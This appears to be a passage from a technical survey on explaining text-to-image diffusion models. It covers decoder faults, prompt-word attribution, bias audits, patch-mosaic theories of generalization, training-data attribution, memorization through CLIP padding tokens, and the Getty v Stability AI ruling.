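The same test can help explain the unreadable shop sign. An investigator encodes and decodes a real photograph with letters of the same size. If the letters stay readable, the autoencoder can handle them, and the fault probably arose before decoding. If they don't, the denoising network could hardly have done better, because it was trained on latent images in which such letters were already damaged.

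The Stable Diffusion 3 paper calls reconstruction quality an upper bound on the quality of generated images. But reconstruction tests the encoder and decoder together. A latent image that the encoder never produces might still decode to perfect letters, though the denoising network would have had no such examples to learn from.

Some errors come from a mismatch between the diffusion model and the decoder. The diffusion model is usually trained to treat errors of the same size equally wherever they occur in the latent image, although some may be more visible than others after decoding. *Boosting Latent Diffusion with Perceptual Objectives* (2024) attributes reduced detail to this mismatch. Adding a training loss based on the decoder's activations improved FID by 6% to 20%.

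Strong guidance can also cause a fault that appears only at decoding. In SDXL, latent values normally lie between about −4 and 4 by the end of the run. In an example from TimothyAlexisVass with a guidance scale of 20, the values spread further and the decoder's output exceeded the range a screen can display. The software cuts off the excess, which destroys detail in those areas. Recentring the channels and pulling in extreme values during denoising gave a better picture, though the evidence is a handful of examples.

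The blue cube is easier to diagnose than the sign because a cube 160 pixels wide covers 20 by 20 latent positions, far more than a small letter does. If the weighted sum of the channels already gives blue over most of that area, the decoder did not cause the error.

### Autoencoders built on recognition networks

Stable Diffusion's encoder was trained only to preserve an image's appearance, but some newer autoencoders use networks trained to represent what the image contains. *Representation Conditioning for Generation* (2026) distinguishes two approaches. VA-VAE and REPA-E keep an ordinary autoencoder but align it with such a network or fine-tune it. A representation autoencoder replaces the encoder with a frozen recognition network such as DINOv2, so only the decoder needs training.

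*Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) reports that diffusion transformers learn faster with this second design and recommends it as the new default. This design's latent images have many more numbers per position than Stable Diffusion's, so they are harder to denoise unless the transformer is modified.

The version of VA-VAE that *SlotDiT* (2026) uses has 32 channels but only one position per 16 by 16 pixels. It represents a 256 by 256 pixel picture with 8,192 numbers, twice as many as Stable Diffusion 1. In the tests by Wu and colleagues at that size, VA-VAE and SDXL both preserved only 6.9% of small words, so aligning the latent image with a recognition network does not solve the small-text problem. Average face similarity was slightly higher with VA-VAE (0.49 against 0.42).

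With a representation autoencoder, researchers might be able to detect "cube" or "sphere" by probing the latent image, without looking inside the denoising network. They could also reuse what they already know about DINOv2's features. But if those features leave out fine detail, the decoder has to generate more of it, and researchers would have to test whether a simple weighted sum still gives the colours.

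### Denoising pixels again

Other researchers have recently returned to models that denoise pixels directly, now using transformers that treat patches of pixels as tokens. Earlier pixel models took a lot of computation to train and were slow to run. Rombach and colleagues noted that a leading pixel model took about five days to produce 50,000 samples on an A100 graphics processor.

A diffusion model without an autoencoder works directly on pixels, so neither compression loss nor a decoder can explain a garbled sign. Its provisional clean image is already a picture and needs no colour conversion. The denoising network has to produce fine detail, such as letters and strands of hair, itself. Explaining that detail therefore means explaining the network's last denoising steps, which interpretability studies of latent models have mostly neglected in favour of layout and content.

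## Explaining the system from its outputs alone

When an image generator runs only on a company's servers, outsiders can still vary the prompt and measure how the pictures change. This method works for image generators of any design.

### Scoring the words of a prompt

The simplest test is to leave out one word and generate the image again. Testing words one at a time misses cases where two words matter mainly in combination. LIME, a popular method for explaining classifiers, removes many combinations of input parts and fits a simple model to the results. SMILE is a variant of LIME that measures distances differently, and Dehghani (2025), in *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE*, adapted it to language models and image-editing models. For images, it has four steps:

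1. Remove different words from the prompt to make a set of variants, and generate an image from each.
2. Measure how far each image is from the one made with the full prompt. Dehghani converts the images to vectors with the recognition network DINOv2 and takes the Wasserstein distance, roughly the least shifting needed to turn one set of numbers into the other.
3. Give each variant a weight that is lower the further its wording is from the full prompt.
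4. Fit a linear model that predicts the image distances from the missing words.

The last two steps use these formulas:

$$w_j = e^{-(\delta_j/\sigma)^2}, \qquad \min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} w_j\Big(\theta_0 + \sum_i \theta_i\, r_{ij} - \Delta_j\Big)^2$$

Here $\delta_j$ is the distance in meaning between variant $j$ and the full prompt, and $\sigma$ sets how fast the weights $w_j$ fall. $\Delta_j$ is the image distance, and $r_{ij}$ is 1 if variant $j$ lacks word $i$ and 0 otherwise. The coefficient $\theta_i$ is the score of word $i$.

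Take the prompt "red metal cube" and five invented results:

| Prompt | Weight | Image distance | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| red metal cube | 1 | 0 | −0.02 |
| metal cube | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.34 |
| red cube | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| red metal | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| cube | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.50 |

The fitted scores are 0.36 for "red", 0.16 for "metal" and 0.92 for "cube", with a constant of −0.02. Removing "red" and "metal" together changed the image by 0.6, more than the sum of their separate effects (0.3 + 0.1). A linear model can't represent this, so the fit raises both scores a little and still predicts too small a change when both words are removed. With equal weights, the scores would be 0.40, 0.20 and 0.95, because the variant that differs most from the full prompt would count for more.

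A score shows how much the picture changes, but not in what way. "Red" would score 0.36 whether removing it turned the cube grey or moved the cube to the other side. To explain the cube's colour, an investigator would measure colour in step 2 instead of overall distance. In *Word-Level Explanations for Analyzing Bias in Text-to-Image Models*, Lin, Monteiro Paes and colleagues (2023) take a similar approach to social bias in Stable Diffusion. They score each word by its influence on the bias in the images, using a language model that predicts missing words.

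### Fixing the seed and averaging over seeds

Each variant of a prompt needs the same seed as the image it is compared with. Suppose two images of "red metal cube" made with different seeds are 0.6 apart. If every variant gets a new seed, removing "metal" may appear to change the image by about 0.6, although most of that difference comes from the starting noise.

With a single seed, however, the scores apply only to that seed. Removing "red" might change the image by 0.3 with one seed, 0.7 with another and 0.2 with a third. The 0.3 is relevant to a user who received the first picture, while the average of 0.4 describes how the model generally responds to the word in this prompt. For $S$ seeds, the average distance is

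$$\bar\Delta_j = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} d\big(I(x,s),\, I(x_j,s)\big)$$

where $I(x,s)$ is the image from the full prompt $x$ and seed $s$, $x_j$ is the variant, and $d$ is the distance between two images.

If a service doesn't let users set the seed, an investigator can generate a group of images for each variant. The difference between the variants' groups then has to be larger than the difference between two groups made from the same prompt.

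### How far to trust the scores

Dehghani tested the method on three diffusion models that edit a picture according to an instruction. The original picture determines much of the result, so the scores may be less reliable for images generated from text alone.

One test measured how well the linear model fits, using 64 variants of the instruction "Transform the weather to make it snowing". The linear model explained 72% of the weighted variation in image distances for InstructPix2Pix, 62% for Img2Img-Turbo and 13% for an inpainting model. With 256 variants, the figure for InstructPix2Pix fell to 51%. Seven words allow only 128 combinations, so the larger set must contain repeats. Adding up separate word scores therefore only roughly describes how these models respond.

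Another test, which the thesis calls accuracy, compared the scores with keywords that Dehghani had marked as important. A keyword scored higher than another word 89% of the time for InstructPix2Pix, 84% for Img2Img-Turbo and 44% for the inpainting model. Chance would give 50%. Like the comparison of heat maps with object outlines, this tests plausibility. If the inpainting model largely ignored the instruction, a low score for "snowing" would be correct.

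The way the method creates and discards variants can also distort the scores. Removing words produces instructions such as "Transform the to it", and Dehghani acknowledges that these may push a model outside its normal range. The method also discards variants whose image did not change significantly, even though they are evidence that the missing words did not matter. This may make some scores too high.

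### Which concepts would have to change

Word scores can be high even when the picture is wrong. Counterfactual evaluation instead measures the mismatch between the prompt and the picture, by finding the smallest set of changes that would make the picture match. Lymperaiou, Filandrianos and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Edits for Generative Evaluation*, use an object detector to list the concepts in the image ($A$) and a language tool to list those in the prompt ($B$). They then look for the cheapest way to turn one list into the other by inserting, deleting and replacing concepts:

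$$\mathrm{cost}(A \to B) = \min \sum_{\text{edits}} d(a,b)$$

The distance $d(a,b)$ between two concepts comes from WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings in a hierarchy. Inserting or deleting a concept is weighted by its distance from the top of the hierarchy. If the prompt includes "food" and the picture shows pasta, no edit is needed, because pasta is a kind of food.

In one example, the prompt mentioned a light and buildings. The detector YOLO-v8 found three cars, a traffic light and a stop sign. The shortest way to edit these objects to match the prompt was to delete the cars, replace the traffic light with a light and replace the stop sign with buildings, for a total edit distance of 59. A second detector, YOLOS, detected more than 20 objects in the same picture, most of them traffic lights. The edit distance rose to 104 solely because the detector changed.

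Lymperaiou and colleagues added up the edits for 10,000 MS-COCO captions and four models, including Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2. The most common insertions were "street", "table" and "tennis", and the paper suggests that the models can't draw these concepts well enough for the detector to find them. "Street" and "tennis" have a simpler explanation. The standard YOLO-v8 recognises only the 80 object types labelled in MS-COCO, which don't include streets or the game of tennis, so even a perfect picture of a street would need an insertion.

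For the picture of a blue cube on a blue sphere, the edit would change the cube's colour from "blue" to "red". But this works only if the list records which colour belongs to which object. If it contains just "red", "blue", "cube" and "sphere", a blue cube on a red sphere matches the prompt without any edits. Even a correct list of edits describes the error without explaining how the model made it.

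### Auditing a model with thousands of images

An audit describes a model's general tendencies. Researchers vary one part of the prompt, keep the rest the same and count some property of the images. In *Stable Bias* (2023), Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues audited Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2 and OpenAI's DALL-E 2. They inserted 146 professions into the phrase "Photo portrait of a …" and had another model caption the images. Among captions that mentioned a gender, the share that mentioned a woman was 38% for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 33% for Stable Diffusion 2 and 20% for DALL-E 2. According to US labour statistics, these professions averaged 47% women.

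Since a generated person has no actual gender or ethnicity, the researchers also used a method without fixed labels. They made 2,040 images from 68 prompts that named combinations of gender and ethnicity, and grouped the images by visual similarity into 24 clusters. They could then measure which clusters were over- or under-represented among the pictures of each profession.

*Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) compared four generations of Stable Diffusion. The study generated 8,000 images, using 20 occupations, five phrasings and 20 seeds for each model. The face analysis software DeepFace then labelled each person as a man or a woman. The share of men was 77.0% in Stable Diffusion 1.5, 77.3% in 2.1, 81.0% in SDXL and 70.1% in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Women make up 48% of US scientists but 1% to 18% of the scientists in the images, depending on the model.

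These gaps are too large to be due to labelling errors, since DeepFace agreed with a human reviewer on 48 of 50 images. The ranking of the models is less certain, because Gupta and Brown ran all four at 512 by 512 pixels, half of SDXL's native width and height, which may have affected SDXL's result. They also used the same 20 seeds throughout. This makes the phrasings easier to compare, but it means the 100 images for each occupation come from only 20 noise arrays, so the paper's margins of error are probably too narrow.

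The paper reports that newer models are more sensitive to phrasing. The standard deviation in the share of men across phrasings averaged 9.6 percentage points in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 13.3 in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. But each phrasing had only 20 images per occupation. If a model draws men 80% of the time, independent samples of that size would have a standard deviation of about 9 points by chance, although reusing the seeds may reduce this.

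*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestrio, 2026) gives much clearer evidence that phrasing matters. It covers two closed commercial systems as they were in January 2026, with 400 images per prompt from each and no fixed seeds. The audit makes no assumptions about the systems' architecture, so its results are not specific to latent diffusion. The table shows the share of images that DeepFace labelled as men. Each prompt also contained the word "photorealistic".

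| Prompt | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
|---|---|---|
| a human being | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| an individual | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| a person | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| someone | 27.5% | 0.5% |

With 400 images, the margin of error is at most about 5 points, so sampling error alone does not explain the differences between phrasings in GPT Image 1.5. Auditors who used only "someone" in their prompts would have concluded that this system favours women. The software classified about 96% of the people from both systems as white.

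An audit's findings also depend on what it measures. *BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) audited five models, including FLUX.1 Dev and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, and found that standard bias measures agreed only partly with people's ratings. *GLEaN* (2026) reports that bias also appears in the setting and in the emotions people see in a face, which a count of men and women would miss.

Audit figures describe a model's behaviour across a set of prompts, but they don't explain individual images. A man appeared in 97% of SDXL's images of programmers, but also in 81% of its images across all 20 occupations. To find out whether the word "programmer" led to a man in a particular image, an investigator would have to replace the word, keep the same seed and see whether the new image still showed a man.

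### Learning how the system works

People who use a closed generator may also want to understand how such systems work in general. *Explainability-in-Action* (Abuzuraiq and Pasquier, 2025) distinguishes behavioural understanding, a mental model of how inputs lead to outputs, from a full account of a model's inner workings. The Diffusion Explainer web page offers some of both, and its study with 56 people provides evidence on whether such explanations help non-experts.

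Participants in the study by Lee and colleagues rated the page above the blog post for explaining guidance, and also for explaining the random seed (4.25 against 2.88 out of 5), the effect of changing a prompt (4.16 against 2.86) and how the prompt guides the image (4.18 against 3.55). Half of them used the page first, and half used the blog post first.

The two explanations differed in content as well as format. The blog post covered the U-Net's architecture and the training process, which the web page left out to stay accessible, so the ratings may partly reflect a preference for less technical material. The quiz did not test understanding; one question, for example, asked which guidance values the page offers.

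Even someone who understood the whole process could not say why one particular cube came out blue. The page has only 13 preset prompts, so users can't examine their own pictures with it. Word scores have the opposite limitation. From them, a user can learn that "red" had little effect on a picture, but nothing about noise or guidance.

### Different mechanisms behind the same outputs

Word scores and audits show how the output depends on the prompt, but different mechanisms can produce the same dependence. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (Hammad and Sowah, 2025) found that DALL-E 3 favoured women, and its pictures of "a data scientist" showed only women. During the experiment, Hammad and Sowah observed that OpenAI changed the prompts before generating the images, and they suggest that this may explain the bias.

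Suppose one generator adds "woman" to 70% of prompts for a data scientist and follows the new prompt exactly. Another leaves the prompt alone, but its denoising network produces a woman 70% of the time. Auditors would measure the same figure for both, however many images they sampled, yet engineers would have to fix a different component in each. Other prompts might reveal the difference, but only if the two systems respond to them differently.

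Luccioni and colleagues note that it is hard to tell which module of such a system is responsible for its behaviour. With open models, researchers can test possible causes. *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023) traces gender bias to the text embedding in three versions of Stable Diffusion, while *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) finds that several internal features can jointly influence one bias. Sampling settings may also contribute, and *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) examines how they affect the gender of the lawyers that Stable Diffusion 2.1 generates.

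The same problem arises with the blue cube. If removing "red" leaves the picture unchanged, the text encoder may have failed to encode the word, the denoising network may not have used it, or a bluish pattern in the noise may have outweighed it. Trying other seeds can help rule out the noise, but telling the encoder and the denoising network apart requires access to the text embedding.

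## How training images shape the output

The text embedding, the attention heads and the sparse features all depend on weights learned from training data. Someone who wants to know why the cube is blue may therefore ask which training images are responsible. If a denoising network met its training objective perfectly, every picture it generated would be a copy of a training image, so the answer would be simple. Real networks mostly produce new pictures, so an explanation must first account for why they don't meet the objective perfectly.

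### The ideal denoiser

For a finite set of training images, one can write down the prediction with the lowest average squared error. It is easiest to see if the noisy image is $z = x + \sigma\epsilon$, a training image $x$ plus noise of size $\sigma$ (sigma). This is the mixture from the noising equation, divided by the weight of the picture. The best estimate of the clean image is then a weighted average of all the training images:

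$$D(z,\sigma) = \sum_i w_i\, x_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{-\lVert z-x_i\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\lVert z-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}}$$

The weight $w_i$ is the probability that the noisy image came from training image $i$.

Suppose the training set contains two one-pixel images, with values −1 and +1, and the noisy value is 0.5. At $\sigma = 1$, the image at +1 gets a weight of 0.73 and the one at −1 gets 0.27, so the estimate is 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46. For any $\sigma$, the estimate at this noisy value is $\tanh(0.5/\sigma^2)$. At $\sigma = 0.3$ it is 0.99997, because noise that small would almost never turn −1 into 0.5.

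The table shows a run that lowers the noise from 1 to 0 in three steps. A step that cuts the noise to 60% of its previous level also cuts the distance between the current value and the estimate to 60%.

| Noise level | Current value | Ideal estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| 0.3 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 1.00 | – |

The run ends exactly at a training image. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, describe the cause as positive feedback. As the value approaches a training image, that image gets more weight and attracts the value more strongly. With small enough steps, every run that starts above zero ends at +1, and every run that starts below zero ends at −1. Runs also end at training images when the training set is large and contains full-sized pictures.

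The ideal denoiser can only reproduce training images, even when it is given a caption. It then averages only over the training images with that caption, and if there is just one, it returns that image for every seed. If a prompt matches no training caption, as may well be the case for "a red cube on a blue sphere", the training objective doesn't determine what the denoiser predicts. A theory of text-to-image models therefore has to explain both how they produce new images and how they respond to new prompts.

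### Mosaics of training patches

Kamb and Ganguli address only new images. They studied small convolutional networks that denoise pixels and take no prompt, and identified two limits that keep these networks from reaching the ideal. The first is locality, meaning that each output pixel depends only on a patch of the input around it. The second is translation symmetry. A convolution applies the same weights everywhere, so shifting the input shifts the output in the same way.

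They then derived the best prediction a network can make within these limits. For the pixel at position $p$, it is

$$D(z,\sigma)_p = \sum_{q} w_q\, q_0, \qquad w_q \propto e^{-\lVert z_{\Omega(p)} - q\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}$$

Here $z_{\Omega(p)}$ is the patch of the noisy image around $p$, $q$ runs over every patch of that size in every training image, and $q_0$ is the central pixel of $q$. The formula has the same form as the ideal denoiser's, but each pixel has its own weights. Distant parts of the picture can therefore end up matching different training images.

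| Limits on the network | What it generates |
|---|---|
| None | Copies of training images |
| Translation symmetry | Shifted copies |
| Locality | Mosaics of patches, each from the same place in some training image |
| Both | Mosaics of patches from any place in any training image |

At the end of a run, every pixel equals the central pixel of the training patch that most resembles its surroundings. In Kamb and Ganguli's simplest example, the training set is one black image and one white image, and the patches are 3 by 3 pixels. Each pixel must then have the majority colour of the patch around it. A stripe one pixel wide fails this condition because only three of the nine pixels in each patch centred on it have its colour. A stripe two pixels wide passes because six of the nine do. On a grid of 32 by 32 pixels whose edges wrap around, about 4.9 million patterns of vertical stripes alone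 satisfy the condition, although the training set has only two images.

*A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) applies the same reasoning to models that denoise discrete tokens, and helps to explain why patches work as building blocks. With two colours, there are 512 possible patches of 3 by 3 pixels but $2^{1024}$ possible images of 32 by 32 pixels. A training set can therefore contain most of the patches that matter but only a tiny share of the possible images. This advantage shrinks as the patches grow, and once a patch covers the whole image, the model copies its training images again.

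### How well the theory predicts real networks

To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli trained two kinds of network, ResNets and U-Nets, on small pictures of digits, clothes, everyday objects and faces. They started each network and the formula from the same noise and compared the resulting images. The formula needs no training, but it needs a patch size, which they matched to the trained networks. The patches were large early in the run and less than about 5 pixels wide near the end.

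The match was close, with a median $r^2$ (the share of the variation in the pixels that the formula accounts for) between 0.89 and 0.96, depending on the dataset and the network. For CIFAR10, a dataset of everyday objects, the paper's abstract gives 0.95 for the best network, but its detailed results give 0.90. The U-Net trained on faces was an exception to the symmetry. The formula matched it better when each patch had to come from the same place in a training image, probably because eyes and mouths always appear in similar positions in that dataset.

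The formula also reproduced the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs and tops with three sleeves. Near the end of a run, one part of the picture develops into a leg without any information about legs more than a few pixels away. Few other explanations of generated images predict which error a given seed will produce.

Adding attention weakens the match. Kamb and Ganguli compared the formula with a publicly available U-Net that has self-attention layers and was trained on CIFAR10. The median $r^2$ fell to 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the ideal denoiser on the same images. In the largest group of images, the network seemed to turn part of the patch mosaic into a coherent object and smooth the background. In other images, it produced a coherent object that looked little like the mosaic.

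### Where the locality comes from

Convolutions are local by construction, but they may not be the only cause of local responses in denoising networks. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (2024) measured how strongly each output pixel of the denoising network DDPM++ responds to each input pixel. At low noise, each output pixel responded almost only to the same position in the input, although the ideal denoiser responds to the whole image. Kamb and Ganguli point out that the networks in that study were not purely convolutional.

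Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2025 that locality comes from the statistics of the images themselves. Their starting point is the Wiener filter, the best estimate of a clean image that uses only weighted sums of noisy pixels. *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (2026) gives it as

$$W_t = \frac{1}{\alpha}\, U\, \mathrm{diag}\!\left(\frac{\alpha^2\lambda}{\alpha^2\lambda+\sigma^2}\right) U^{T}$$

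where $U$ contains the directions along which the training images vary, $\lambda$ is the variance along each direction, and $\alpha$ and $\sigma$ are the weights of picture and noise. Each row of $W_t$ shows how much every noisy pixel contributes to the estimate of one clean pixel. Lukoianov and colleagues turn the row into a mask and compare the noisy image with the training images only at the pixels inside it.

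A calculation with two pixels shows why such a mask is local. In this example, each pixel has a variance of 1, $\alpha$ is 1, and neighbouring pixels have a correlation of 0.9. If the noise variance is also 1, the estimate of the first pixel uses a weight of 0.37 for its own noisy value and 0.28 for its neighbour's. For a distant pixel with a correlation of 0.1, the weights are 0.50 and 0.03, so a mask can leave the distant pixel out. When the noise variance drops to 0.01, the weights for the first pixel and its close neighbour are 0.95 and 0.04. The useful region therefore shrinks as the noise decreases, as Kamb and Ganguli found in trained networks.

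Both accounts can be right, since a convolution limits the information a network can use and the statistics determine which of it is useful. But they have different implications for newer models. If the statistics are enough to make a network local, a diffusion transformer could also become local, even though its attention layers connect every part of the image.

### Why this does not yet explain Stable Diffusion

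Kamb and Ganguli limited their tests to simple datasets because more complex ones require models with attention and latent spaces, which their theory doesn't cover. Stable Diffusion has both. Each position in its latent image represents 8 by 8 pixels, so a mosaic of latent patches would combine much larger pieces of training pictures, and the decoder would then blend them. The results on small pixel images therefore don't show how well such a mosaic would predict Stable Diffusion's output.

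A patch theory also doesn't explain how the prompt or guidance shapes the image. It could explain why the side of a cube has a plausible texture and a clean edge, but not how a network combines "red", "cube", "blue" and "sphere" in an arrangement that may appear in none of its training images.

### Tracing a picture to training images

Training-data attribution tries to measure how much each training image contributed to a generated one. In the ideal test, researchers remove one image, retrain the model from scratch, and generate the picture again from the same prompt and seed. The order of the training examples and the initial weights must also stay the same, or the two models will differ for reasons unrelated to the missing image. Testing each of the billions of training images this way would require a separate training run.

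Gradient-based methods estimate the result without retraining. The gradient of the loss on an image shows how a small change to each weight would change the model's error on that image. If $g$ is the gradient for the generated picture and $g_i$ the gradient for training image $i$, then removing image $i$ would raise the loss on the generated picture by about

$$\text{influence}(i) \approx \frac{1}{N}\; g^{T} H^{-1} g_i$$

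Here $N$ is the number of training images and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss with respect to the weights. $H$ measures how sharply that loss rises when the weights move away from their trained values.

Suppose a model has two weights and a generated picture has the gradient (2, 1). Training image A has the gradient (3, 0) and image B has (0, 2). Without $H$, the scores are 6 for A and 2 for B. If the second derivatives are 6 for the first weight and 1 for the second, with no interaction between them, the scores become 2 × 3/6 = 1 for A and 1 × 2/1 = 2 for B. Many other images also constrain the weight that A affects, so removing A would change little.

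For a diffusion model, the gradients have to be averaged over many noise levels and noise samples. A full gradient for Stable Diffusion takes up gigabytes, and the full matrix $H$ is far too large to compute, so practical methods compress the gradients and approximate $H$. The formula also assumes that training reached a minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with large networks.

Attribution by unlearning reverses the procedure. Researchers change the weights to make the model worse at denoising the generated picture, then check which training images it also denoises worse. If the change is $\eta H^{-1} g$ for some small $\eta$, the loss on training image $i$ rises by about $\eta\, g_i^{T} H^{-1} g$, which is the influence formula up to a constant factor. Each generated picture requires only one change to the model, instead of one retraining for every training image. But a careless change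 raises the loss on everything, so the method has to protect unrelated abilities.

All of these estimates need checking against retraining, at least on a small scale. One check is to remove the highest-ranked images, retrain the model, and measure whether it has become worse at denoising the generated picture. This needs two controls, one removing the same number of random images and the other removing the images that look most like the generated picture.

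### Influence and resemblance

The second control matters because people tend to look for sources by similarity. With the ideal denoiser, retraining without an image only means leaving that image out of the sum, so the difference between influence and resemblance can be calculated exactly. The table uses the earlier example, with a noisy value of 0.5 and $\sigma = 1$:

| Training images | Estimate at this step | Final output |
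|---|---|---|
| −1 and +1 | 0.46 | +1 |
| −1 and two copies of +1 | 0.69 | +1 |
| Only −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Only +1 | 1 | +1 |

In the second row, each copy of +1 is identical to the output. Removing one copy leaves the output unchanged because the other remains, but removing both changes it to −1. A test that removes one image at a time would therefore show no influence from either copy. The web contains many copies of popular pictures, so tests on real models should remove whole groups of near-duplicates together.

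A training image can also influence an output it doesn't resemble. Removing the image at −1 moves the estimate from 0.46 to 1, even though the run was already heading for +1. In Stable Diffusion, thousands of photographs of blue cars and blue walls may have influenced the blue of a generated cube more than the few training pictures of blue cubes did.

A large training set may make each image dispensable. *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023) trained two models on non-overlapping sets of faces and generated pictures from the same noise. With enough training images, the two models produced nearly identical faces. Neither set was necessary to produce such a face, and the training images that most influenced it would be completely different for each model.

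For the small networks that Kamb and Ganguli studied, it would make more sense to attribute individual pixels to training images than to attribute the whole picture. Each pixel comes from the centre of one training patch, and neighbouring regions may come from different images. But if a pixel's patch were missing, the next most similar one would take its place, often with almost the same colour.

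"Training data attribution" can also mean testing whether one model was trained on pictures generated by another, which is how Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024) use the term in *Training Data Attribution*. They look for training examples that the first model has memorized and check whether the second model responds similarly to the same captions. They also train comparison models with and without generated pictures, an approach that distinguished the sources of a model's training data with over 85% accuracy. These results concern a whole model and its dataset, so an artist could not use them to find out whether a particular drawing had influenced a particular picture.

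### When the model does copy

For some prompts, Stable Diffusion behaves much like the ideal denoiser and reproduces a training image. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Carlini, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this by generating pictures from training captions and searching for near-copies. Later research has often linked this memorization to duplicates in the training set. Duplicates give one picture more weight in the loss, and if a caption belongs to only that picture, the model has no other images to average over.

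In *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, Kim and No (2026) studied which part of the text embedding triggers the copying of a training image. They collected 458 prompts that reliably make Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduce a training image. They took 86 from an earlier list and selected the other 372 from a larger collection, keeping a prompt only if the images from ten seeds all scored at least 0.5 on SSCD, a similarity score for detecting copies.

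They then changed parts of the embedding and compared the new picture with the one from the unchanged embedding. "Zero" in the table means that they replaced the vectors with zeros. The start token stayed in place throughout.

| Words | End token | Padding | Similarity (SSCD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Zero | Unchanged | 0.95 |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Copies of the end token's vector | 0.85 |
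| Average padding vector | Average padding vector | Unchanged | 0.50 |
| Copies of the end token's vector | Unchanged | Copies of the end token's vector | 0.49 |
| Zero | Unchanged | Unchanged | 0.42 |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Zero | 0.07 |
| Unchanged | Zero | Zero | 0.04 |

The model still produced the copy without the end token, but not without the padding. Stable Diffusion 1 pads prompts by repeating the end token, and Kim and No argue that this repetition amplifies the token's summary of the prompt and so drives memorization. All the memorized prompts reported before their study have fewer than 40 tokens, which leaves more than 30 places for padding.

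They present the result as contradicting *Padding Tone*, but that study did not test Stable Diffusion 1, so both findings can be correct.

Kim and No also write that the words have minimal influence, which is a stronger claim than their results support. Without the words, the average similarity was 0.42, below their own threshold for a copy. Setting vectors to zero is also a rough test. A zero vector produces a key with a match score of 0, so it still takes a share of the attention but contributes nothing. Dozens of them could weaken the whole prompt.

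Kim and No got better evidence from a gentler change, replacing the padding with the token for an exclamation mark before encoding so that the encoder produced ordinary vectors for those places. The similarity fell to 0.14, and to 0.08 when they also set the end token to zero. The pictures still matched their prompts, with CLIP scores of 0.32 and 0.31. They also varied more with the seed, as the average visual difference between seeds (LPIPS) rose from 0.04 with the original embedding to 0.64 with the new padding. Because the exclamation marks come after the prompt, CLIP's encoder can still include information from the prompt in their vectors, which may explain why the prompt kept its effect.

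On 1,500 ordinary prompts, the change left the CLIP score at 0.35, though that score would hardly register swapped colours.

| Method | Similarity to the memorized picture (SSCD) | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| New padding, end token set to zero | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| 70% of the padding set to zero | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| New padding only | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| Best of four earlier methods | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| The other three earlier methods | 0.51 to 0.58 | 0.31 to 0.32 |

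These experiments show how a prompt retrieves a memorized picture from a finished model, but not that repeated end tokens caused the model to memorize it in training. Kim and No base that claim on Stable Diffusion 2.1, which pads prompts with a different token and almost never reproduces a training image exactly. They attribute this to the padding rather than to the removal of duplicates from the training data or changes to the architecture. But versions 1.4 and 2.1 differ in all of these respects, as well as in their text encoders. Retraining version 1.4 with only the padding changed would isolate the padding's effect.

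The new padding also does not change the denoising network's weights, so a different embedding might still retrieve the image, as in *Finding DoRI*. Kim and No did not test Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX.1. Repeated end tokens cannot have the same effect in FLUX.1 because it takes only one vector from CLIP.

### What a court decided about stored copies

Whether a model contains copies of its training images is also a legal question. In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (High Court of Justice, 2025), the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, in London. By the end of the trial, Getty had dropped its claim about the training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It had also dropped its claim about infringing outputs, after Stability blocked the prompts in question. Its main remaining copyright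 claim was that the model was an "infringing copy" and that Stability had brought it into the country.

The court's technical account came largely from an expert witness, Professor Brox, whose evidence on this point nobody challenged. He explained that diffusion models learn the statistics of patterns associated with concepts in the captions, instead of storing the pictures. He supported this by comparing the LAION-5B dataset, which takes up about 220 terabytes when downloaded, with the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.1 to 1.4, which fit in a 3.44-gigabyte file, about 64,000 times smaller.

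This comparison rules out storing all the training images, but the file could still hold some of them. At two bytes per number, one of Stable Diffusion 1's latent images takes up about 33 kilobytes. Storing all 458 of Kim and No's memorized pictures this way would take about 15 megabytes, or 0.4% of the file. The experts in the case agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce nearly identical copies of training images, and according to the parties' agreed technical primer, a network can generalize and memorize at the same time.

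Memorization did not affect the outcome, because Getty did not argue that the model stored its photographs. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith found no evidence that the model had memorized any of the works at issue. She accepted that an electronic file can be an infringing copy, but only if the file has contained a copy of the work at some point. A memory chip that holds a protected work for a fraction of a second meets this condition. Training on copies had altered the model's weights, but in her view the weights had never contained a copy, so the claim about the model failed.

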